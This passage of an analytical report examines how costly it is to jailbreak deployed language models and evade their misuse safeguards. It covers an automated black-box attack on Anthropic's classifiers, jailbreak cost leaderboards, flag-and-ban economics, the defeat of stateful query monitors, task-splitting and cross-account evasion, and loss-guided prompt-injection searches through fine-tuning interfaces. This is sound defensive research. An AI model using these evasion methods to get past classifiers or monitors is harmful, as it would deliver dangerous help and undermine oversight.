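| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
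| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with follow-up prompting | 68% | – |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with follow-up prompting | 94.3% |

The averages cover only attempts that produced an answer, and they are lower when blocked and refused attempts count as zero. The two columns also come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that one company's classifier is weaker than the other's.

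An attack built on a single question also worked on other questions, which makes it a universal jailbreak. An attacker would need all 660,000 search queries to get even one answer, but wouldn't have to repeat the search for later questions. Over 1,000 harmful questions, that averages 660 search queries each. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent on Claude and half that on GPT-5, so money was hardly an obstacle.

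Other test conditions were much more favorable than those an ordinary user would face. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method. Their accounts were exempt from enforcement, and they write that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. They also used a simple jailbreak that people had already found to get past the model's own refusal training, so the program only had to get past the classifiers. This last advantage probably matters least, because people routinely get past refusal training.

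Davies and colleagues report that the search set off a large number of flags. Even if the classifiers had flagged only 1% of the queries sent to Claude, they would have raised 6,600 flags. An attacker who sees only a yes-or-no label for each query can't easily avoid flags. The label carries a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a flag is 1%, it carries 0.08 bits on average, so an attacker who kept the chance that low would need at least twelve times as many queries to learn as much.

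The result shows that hiding a model's weights and returning nothing but a refusal is not enough to keep a company safe. Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against its classifiers, and that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. But Davies and colleagues note that the classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Experienced research engineers who tried to rebuild the method from the published paper, which leaves out important details, found that they would have to do substantial further research.

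The attack also assumes a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same verdict on the same text. Davies and colleagues did not test it on highly random ones. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query may help, even if each is vulnerable by itself. It also suggests that probes that read the model's activations may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, and that training a classifier on successful attack strings may help it catch new ones.

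### Easier targets

Beating some of the strongest classifiers in use has taken hundreds of thousands of queries. Davies and colleagues first tried their method on a simple classifier, the small model GPT-4.1-nano with a page of instructions, and it needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Adding random strings to the request did not work in the experiment. A reduced version of the method worked but took about five times as many queries. A better-designed attack can therefore need far fewer queries, and 660,000 is unlikely to be the minimum for Claude's classifiers.

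An attacker can break models that rely mostly on their own refusal training within a few dozen queries. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 published attacks against six older models, counting a request as broken if any try within a fixed limit succeeded. With up to 36 queries for each of 100 harmful requests, the best attack succeeded on 98% of the requests for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain request 80 times succeeded on 11% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

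Success in this experiment meant one harmful answer, as judged by another language model, while the UK team was looking for a reusable method that yields detailed answers. The requests also covered general misuse, not just the biological questions that the strongest classifiers guard most closely. Still, the number of queries an attacker needs can differ by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on the safeguard and the attacker's goal, so a company learns very little about its risk from knowing only that an attacker has black-box access.

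### How long people take

Before the UK program beat Anthropic's classifiers, outside participants had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version, according to Davies and colleagues. The participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system over seven days, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Four participants extracted harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

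One success in 3,700 hours gives a very uncertain estimate of the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If people find universal jailbreaks at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 660 hours to more than 100,000. The total is also a poor guide to how long the successful person took, since they may have needed a few dozen hours while hundreds of others failed.

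The crowd sent roughly half as many messages as the automated attack later did. The two efforts may have taken similar amounts of human work. Six people wrote the UK paper, and three months of full-time work by all of them would come to about 3,000 hours. But a team with a finished program can run it again for a few hundred dollars, while a crowd has to start over if the company fixes the flaw it found.

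Specialists are much faster. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month, Davies (2025) said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase that is probably the same comparison. He also said that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Companies have put their strongest safeguards around biology, so a single time for a whole system would hide most of the difference.

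The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Davies's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Because the subject was cybersecurity, this doesn't show whether safeguards against biological misuse have improved or worsened since the seven-hour result.

Seven hours is about a five-hundredth of 3,700, but the AISI team's experience and software help explain the gap. Its experts have attacked the products of most leading developers for more than two years, and they reuse methods that worked before. The Star describes the team using its own program to send thousands of automated prompts to another system before that system gave the forbidden answer. An hour of expert time can therefore include a very large number of queries, so a company that wants to know what an ordinary user could do would need both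 the hours and the number of queries.

Davies's talk also reports that his team found models with published weights about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Hidden weights don't account for all of this difference, because a closed product usually has classifiers around it as well, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. According to the talk, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, which gives little support to the hope that models will become safer simply by becoming more capable.

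### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses the effort in dollars. In the full report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, imagine an attacker who has a large stock of published jailbreak techniques and tries random combinations of them. The attacker tests each combination on eight harmful requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors face about a hundred requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that works on at least three quarters. Roughly, then,

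cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are a smaller weakness than ten different tricks. The headline costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are for a jailbreak that works broadly in at least one area of misuse. The costs are different for an attacker who wants a jailbreak in a particular area.

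| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

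"Over $14,200" is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, used where the search found none. It is not what FAR.AI spent or a price at which a jailbreak is known to be available. If a share q of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random ones would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.003. So Timm and colleagues can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in a thousand work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. They convert that number of attempts into dollars to get the bound.

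This bound applies only to attackers who use the same set of techniques. Timm and colleagues left out every method that learns from the target's responses, including the UK attack, because such searches were too expensive to run across so many models and requests. The UK team spent only $330 on queries, not counting months of salaries, to beat the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than Fable 5. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 must cost at least $14,200.

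The low figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's time. They also depend on how the attacker divides the testing. An attacker who skips the first quick test and checks every combination in full would pay $719 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok instead of $102, and about $3,300 on Gemini instead of $307. The models rank in the same order by price under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

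The attacker's skill changes the result more than any of these settings. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work, and 77% of those were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 46% on Gemini. With the same access, the expert's combinations were about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found.

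Automated judges decided which answers counted as jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures, so the true number of working jailbreaks is probably higher. But Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, so an attacker could pay $58 for instructions that are wrong.

### How much ability survives a bypass

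Older results gave companies some reason to hope that jailbroken models would give poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, measured a fall in Claude Opus 4's science scores. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether jailbreaks still make newer models' answers worse. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers targeting real safeguards.

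Zhu and colleagues report the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken as a share of its normal accuracy, so a model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. A stronger model decodes it and still has enough capacity left to work through the science.

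The UK attack reduced model accuracy even less. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against the company's own deployed classifiers and got 135 attack strings from a single run. Across the three models these classifiers protect, the strings got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the newest classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. For Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the loss was about 2%. Complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier.

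The researchers also tested whether the strings in the UK attack that fool the classifier more thoroughly also confuse the model more, which would help defenders. They found no such pattern. They suspect that the added text shifts the classifier's output but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the text and answer normally.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable. The advice is more credible because it rules out an argument that their own employer could have used. Their method slightly favours the attacker, because for each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the questions and used the correct answers to pick the best result. An attacker could make the same choice by practising on public test questions, but that takes more queries.

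Multiple-choice accuracy is also an incomplete measure of harmful help. In the UK test, Claude's first answers contained only about a quarter of the details on the researchers' list, and follow-up prompting raised this to 68%. So the model may keep its knowledge after a bypass but not give all of it at the first request. Jailbreaks in general also reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

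The loss may be even larger when an attacker wants the model to carry out a long task rather than answer a question. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a selection of the jailbreaks on an agent task, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The jailbreaks cut the model's performance by 40% on average.

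## Whether monitoring makes queries too expensive

The UK team that bypassed the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid $330 for 660,000 queries, using accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary attacker would have to replace accounts as the company closed them, which could cost far more than the queries. Monitoring can therefore make a long search very expensive, but it adds little to the cost of an attack that needs only a few tries.

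### The price of a flag

Research on query attacks usually counts every query alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the main cost of attacking a security system. Someone who uploads a picture of a puppy to a social network pays almost nothing, while someone whose picture the network flags as pornography may lose the account. Their formula gives the two kinds of query different prices:

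cost = all queries × base price + flagged queries × price of a flag.

One experiment ran existing label-only attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted to escape. The classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. The share is high because these attacks search for the boundary between two labels, which requires sending inputs on both sides of it.

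Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to use fewer flagged queries, although this required more unflagged ones. The table compares some of the new versions with the originals on ImageNet.

| Original attack | Version | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Fewest flags | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
| RayS | Compromise | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
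| OPT | Fewest flags | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| OPT | Compromise | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times more |
| HopSkipJump | Fewest flags | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |

The original HopSkipJump attack needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. The new version triggers about 340 fewer flags but makes over 1.1 million more unflagged queries, so it is cheaper only if a flag costs over 3,000 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether the new version is cheaper.

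The redesigned RayS attack is a clearer gain. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. If each account could take seven flags, the number of violations after which Facebook restricts an account for a day, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector's owner sold access to it and didn't penalise customers for sending such images.

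Chatbot attackers can't count on the same savings. The redesigned attacks approach the boundary in small steps, and text has no small steps.

### What bans would add to a long search

The formula gives a rough price for the UK search if the attacker had no exemption. The flag rate, ban threshold and account price used here are invented for illustration. Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, the company bans an account after ten flags, and a new account costs $5. The attacker would get 330,000 flags and go through 33,000 accounts, paying $165,000 for the accounts and $330 for the queries. Each flag would cost 50 cents, 1,000 times as much as a query.

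| Changed assumption | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $165,330 |
| Each query costs ten times as much | 33,000 | $168,300 |
| The classifier flags 99% of queries | 65,340 | $327,030 |
| The classifier flags 1%, and the search takes no longer | 660 | $3,630 |
| The classifier flags 1%, and the search takes 12.4 times as many queries | About 8,200 | About $45,000 |
| The company bans after one flag | 330,000 | $1,650,330 |
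| The company bans after 100 flags | 3,300 | $16,830 |
| A new account costs $0.50 | 33,000 | $16,830 |
| A new account costs $50 | 33,000 | $1,650,330 |
| The search takes 30,000 queries | 1,500 | $7,515 |

The price of a query barely matters. The cost of accounts rises or falls in proportion to each of the other assumptions, so the one that can vary most in practice matters most.

The share of flagged queries starts at one half, so it can at most double. An attacker can try to lower it, but a search that rarely triggers a flag also yields less information per query, so lowering the share to 1% would take at least 12.4 times as many queries. This fiftyfold reduction in the share would therefore cut the bill only to a little over a quarter of its original size.

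The company chooses how many flags to tolerate before banning a user, but a stricter limit bans more innocent users. In the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If all of those flags were mistakes and fell at random, a user who sent 2,000 queries would get one flag on average. A ban after the first flag would hit 63% of such users, while a ban after the tenth would hit about one in nine million. Real mistakes don't fall at random, since a biology student will trigger a biology classifier far more often than a novelist will. To avoid banning the student, the company has to tolerate more flags or have someone look at the account.

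The price of a new account can vary most. The attack again costs $330, plus some trouble, if a banned user can return at once with a free email address, but it costs $16.5 million if each return costs $500. A higher price makes signing up harder for everyone, but it doesn't make the company ban more innocent people. Since the price matters most here, a company that wants its bans to deter attackers should consider raising it before lowering the number of flags it tolerates.

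Even a high price wouldn't stop every attacker. A group that wanted answers to 1,000 harmful questions could spread the $165,330 across them, or about $165 per question. Bans hardly affect short attacks. If an attacker breaks a safeguard within 36 tries, as happened with the refusal training of some older models in Luo and Han's experiment, the attacker needs at most four accounts, which cost $20 in total, even if every failed try is flagged.

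### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A company can also look for patterns of queries that suggest an attacker is searching for a bypass. An attacker using finite differences on the earlier linear classifier sends (2, 1, 1), then (2.1, 1, 1), (2, 1.1, 1) and (2, 1, 1.1). The last input is on average 0.13 away from the previous three. If ordinary users' inputs are usually several units apart, such a cluster is suspicious even when the classifier flags none of its inputs.

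Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on this idea for images. Their system stores each user's recent queries in compressed form, using a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar codes. It measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among the stored ones, and if the distance is too small, the company cancels the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. They judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need to succeed. In their own tests, it still worked against attackers who disguised their queries.

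Four years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated this defence and three newer ones in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Existing attacks had almost never succeeded against the best of the four. The most successful of the adapted attacks worked almost every time on several datasets, using a number of queries the researchers considered practical. The attackers didn't know which defence they faced, and the defences stayed on throughout. Each rejection or ban gave the attacker some information about what the defence counted as too similar.

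Feng and colleagues also point out that a defence which stores queries separately for each account fails trivially if new accounts are cheap. Two of the four defences therefore compare queries from all users. One of these, Blacklight, rejects a suspicious query without banning anyone, so the attacker loses only that query.

As in the white-box breaks, a defence looked strong until someone designed an attack for it. But Feng and colleagues needed no access to the weights, so their work is direct evidence that attackers who can only send queries can get past this kind of monitoring, at least for images and malware detection.

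There is also a mathematical limit on how well similarity detection can work. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive it first for a simple model. Suppose each input is a single number, and the defence rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags a query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. The attacker sends a natural input and then copies of it with random noise of standard deviation β. If α is the rate of false alarms, then

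detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(1/(2β)))(1 − α),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The middle factor, 2(1 − Φ(1/(2β))), is the chance that the noise is larger than one half, which is enough to carry a query from the centre of its interval into another one. With α = 0.1% and β = 0.25, the defence can catch at most 95.5% of the noisy copies. With β = 1, it can catch at most 38.4%, and accepting false alarms on 10% of queries would raise that limit only to 44.5%.

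Hooda and colleagues prove a similar bound for more general defences and find the same trade-off in tests on up to a million images. But an attacker can't add unlimited noise because, as Feng and colleagues note, larger changes to a query also make its answer less useful to the search.

Some of these defences work better when designed for one kind of data. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several warning signs across all users, including how similar the queries are and which features they share. Rashid and Such report that this lowered the success rate of query attacks on Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80%, and that even an attacker who knew the whole system gained little. These results come from the designers' own tests, as did the early results for the four defences that Feng and colleagues defeated.

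For a chatbot, similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack, because people reword the same question several times and a business may send thousands of messages that differ only in a customer's name. A monitor for language models therefore has to assess the purpose of the queries as well as their similarity.

### Monitoring users of language models

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate input and output monitors as standard for frontier models. An attacker can try to avoid them by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 hard multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked directly, mostly because it refused to answer. An attacker using a much weaker model of their own scored 50.6% with the best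 splitting method and at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question.

A detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Meta's open safeguard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and only 0.60 on the innocent-looking pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

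The researchers then judged each user as a whole. Their monitor kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 out of as many as 400, and gave them to a language model to read together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, retrained Llama Guard. Users who mixed in many harmless queries still caused far more false alarms. The method also requires the company to link all of a person's queries, so it doesn't help against someone with many accounts.

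*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks spread across sessions and accounts. It cites an operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the misuse later by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The paper's monitor is designed to make such connections during the attack. It gives each request a suspicion score, groups related conversations from different accounts, and has a language model review a group when enough evidence has built up.

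The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same rate of wrongful refusals caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations.

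Real traffic is a much harder test. If one conversation in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A company could send flagged conversations for closer review instead of refusing them, but it couldn't close 147 innocent accounts to stop one attacker. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

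Six red-teamers also attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its internal scores and open new accounts freely, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which they tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused versions of the same jailbreak under different names. A monitor that connects 33,000 accounts could therefore make a long search more expensive by closing many of them before each had collected ten flags. But the researchers conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

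A monitor also has to act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations in which an AI agent used tools. A monitor got credit for timing only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the harmful goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions identified conversations containing a split-up attack with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm within that window in those attacks. An alarm after the last step may still lead to a ban, but the attacker will already have received the help.

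### Bans, identity checks and patches

Companies close accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports in its *Transparency Hub* that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Earlier editions list 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition). The February 2025 edition also lists 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500, or about 4%, succeeded. This rate is little help in estimating how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users may never appeal.

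The eightfold rise in 2026 doesn't show that eight times as many people tried to misuse Claude. In 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. The 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so the later totals may include people banned only for signing up from an unsupported country. The totals also don't show how many banned users had attacked a safeguard, how many flags they had collected, or how many came back.

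Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026, so the 33,000 accounts in the illustrative attack would equal about half a day's bans. They might not stand out unless the company linked them to each other. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automatic detection and user reports, but user reports are unlikely to reveal an attacker who interacts only with a chatbot.

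An identity check makes it harder for a banned attacker to return. Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered accounts tied to a payment card or phone number, which an attacker can buy in bulk. A check against an official document costs more to get around and lets a company ban the person instead of the account. But companies lose customers if they ask everyone for a passport, and checking identity only for sensitive uses leaves the ordinary product open to anonymous accounts. The selective check still helps indirectly. If a company gives vetted researchers a less restricted system, as OpenAI does, it can block more borderline requests from everyone else with less harm to legitimate research.

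Patching makes the attacker pay for the search again. Suppose a jailbreak costs $165,330 to find and works until the company changes its classifier. If the company changes it after 30 days, the attacker pays about $5,500 for each day of use, and if it does so after three days, about $55,000. Without bans, the search costs only $330, so the attacker would pay just $110 a day even if the company patched every three days. Patches are therefore much more useful to a company that also makes accounts expensive.

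A useful patch also has to block more than the reported text. Zhu and colleagues got 135 strings from one run of the UK attack, so blocking one would leave the attacker with the others, unless training the classifier on that string also stops similar ones. But the company can't patch a jailbreak until it learns that the jailbreak exists, and an attacker who has paid for one has good reason to use it sparingly.

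### Attacks that monitoring misses

Monitoring counts failed attempts, so it works worst against attackers who make theirs elsewhere, such as on an open model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say that their defence cannot detect such attacks, and they propose combining it with a model trained to resist them. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own answers still triggers flags while collecting those answers. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, which would cost only $325 at $5 per account.

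A crowd can also spread its failed attempts across many accounts. Suppose one try in 1,000 works and the company bans an account after ten flags. A person who stops after nine tries has a 0.9% chance of success. If 500 people each make nine different tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.9%, and no account reaches ten flags. A monitor that compares accounts may detect that many of them are sending versions of the same jailbreak, but it has much less evidence to link 500 strangers who each try their own idea.

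Some attacks work on the first try. The classifier misses the request, so there is no flag to count. A slower, more powerful check may find the conversation afterwards, as Anthropic plans to do with its offline classifiers. The company can then close the account and patch the flaw, which may prevent further misuse, but the attacker already has the first answer.

The experiments also did not measure the main quantities in the cost formula for a deployed chatbot. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated the number of accounts from published rules, the UK team was exempt from bans, and both studies by Brown and colleagues used simulated users. None of these studies measured what an attacker pays to return after a real ban, or how often a company links the new account to the old one. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging a defence by the number of flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding.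 Researchers could test a chatbot with bans switched on and report both that number and the number of accounts lost. A company could then replace the invented figures in the $165,330 estimate with measured ones.

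## How closed a deployed system stays

A long search is hard to carry out when an attacker sees only answers and refusals and can lose an account each time a query is flagged. But many products return more than answers and refusals. Companies also publish papers about their safeguards, release open models that resemble their closed ones, and may have files stolen. An attacker who starts with black-box access may therefore have grey-box access a year later, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

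### Probabilities, scores and refusals

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some companies let developers see these probabilities, usually only for the most likely tokens. Several attacks on the twelve language-model defences used such numbers to judge how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding.

The probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer is a table of weights W that turns the model's final activations g into scores, z = Wg. There are far more scores than activations, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

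Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and two final activations, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If g = (2, 1), the scores are (2, 1, 3), and if g = (5, −1), they are (5, −1, 4). The third score is always the sum of the other two. Someone who sees enough of these lists can tell that the model has only two final activations. They can also recover W, but only up to a linear change of coordinates for the activations. The same reasoning showed that ada has 1,024 final activations and babbage 2,048.

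One layer is of little use to someone who wants to bypass a safeguard, because it doesn't let them compute gradients through the rest of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other things researchers have extracted from large language models, such as prompts and the procedure for choosing the next token, but these are also isolated components.

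OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack cost about a tenth as much when a developer could both see probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, so a company can hinder it by forbidding that combination. OpenAI has gone further with its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return probabilities at all, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

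In June 2026, however, OpenAI began letting developers request scores for both the prompt and the answer from its moderation model, a separate classifier for harmful content. OpenAI doesn't say in the changelog whether it uses these scores when blocking requests. If the moderation model resembles the classifiers that do the blocking, its scores show roughly how close a prompt came to being blocked. Otherwise, they only give an attacker another imperfect surrogate.

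A refusal can also help an attacker if it shows which layer blocked the request, as the interface to Claude Opus 4 did when the STACK team tested it. Suppose a request must pass two classifiers, and one wording in 100 gets past each. An attacker who can tell which classifier refused can work on one at a time and needs about 200 tries on average, while an attacker who can't tell has to get past both at once, which takes about 10,000.

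### Fine-tuning interfaces

Several companies let developers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The developer uploads inputs with the outputs they want, and the company reports the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those outputs. In its usual form,

loss = −ln P(wanted output | input).

If one wording of a prompt gives the wanted output a probability of 1% and another gives it 2%, the losses are 4.61 and 3.91. Someone typing into a chatbot would probably see the same unhelpful answer both times, but the loss shows that the second wording came closer.

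In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this signal against Google's Gemini models. Their training runs changed the model so little that the reported losses still described the original. They targeted prompt injection rather than harmful help, and tried to strengthen 40 existing human-written injections. To check that the losses mattered, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

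| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The losses accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement on each model. The rest came from trying many variants and keeping the best. The searches took about 15 hours per injection on the older model and 60 on the newer one, but together they cost less than $10 because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time.

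The losses helped less against a model the researchers hadn't used in the search. When they tried the finished texts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, those guided by losses succeeded 60.5% or 63.5% of the time, depending on which model they came from, compared with 55.5% and 53% for those guided by random numbers.

Companies scan training data for forbidden content, which would be another obstacle for an attacker seeking harmful help. Labunets and colleagues note that attackers can evade such scans by encoding the data. Besides getting a score, an attacker who does so avoids monitoring that only counts blocked chats, because the search takes place outside the chat product. To detect the search, the company would also have to watch fine-tuning jobs.

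Google learned of the attack in November 2024 and restricted the interface in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It also required developers to train on at least four examples at a time, so they could no longer match a loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues couldn't confirm whether Google had also tightened Vertex AI, its platform for businesses.

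OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* notice, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, less active customers followed in July, and the remaining ones can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The notice gives no security reason. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, reports that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The same attack may not work there. When Labunets and colleagues compared providers in April 2025, the minimum learning rate for Claude on Amazon was already far too high for their method.

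### Copying the safeguard

An attacker who wants to get past a classifier doesn't need its exact weights, only a copy that makes similar decisions. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker may be able to build the copy without triggering a single flag. The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) and offset −3 gives these scores to four harmless inputs:

| Input | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
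| (0, 0, 0) | −3 | No |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | No |
| (0, 1, 0) | −4 | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1 | No |

The first row gives the offset, and subtracting it from the other scores gives the three weights. The attacker now has a perfect copy and can search it offline. With label-only feedback, the same four queries all return "not flagged" and reveal almost nothing.

In a similar case in 2019, the security company Proofpoint's commercial email filter wrote its spam scores into the headers of emails, the technical lines that most readers never see. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, says that anyone who collected these scores could build a copy-cat classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that score well. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers who found the flaw did this and got malicious emails past the live product.

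Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the catalogue number, rated the flaw low severity, 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers had a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. Outsiders could read the scores only because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the headers attached. Customers could stop this by rejecting mail to invalid addresses earlier or by removing the headers.

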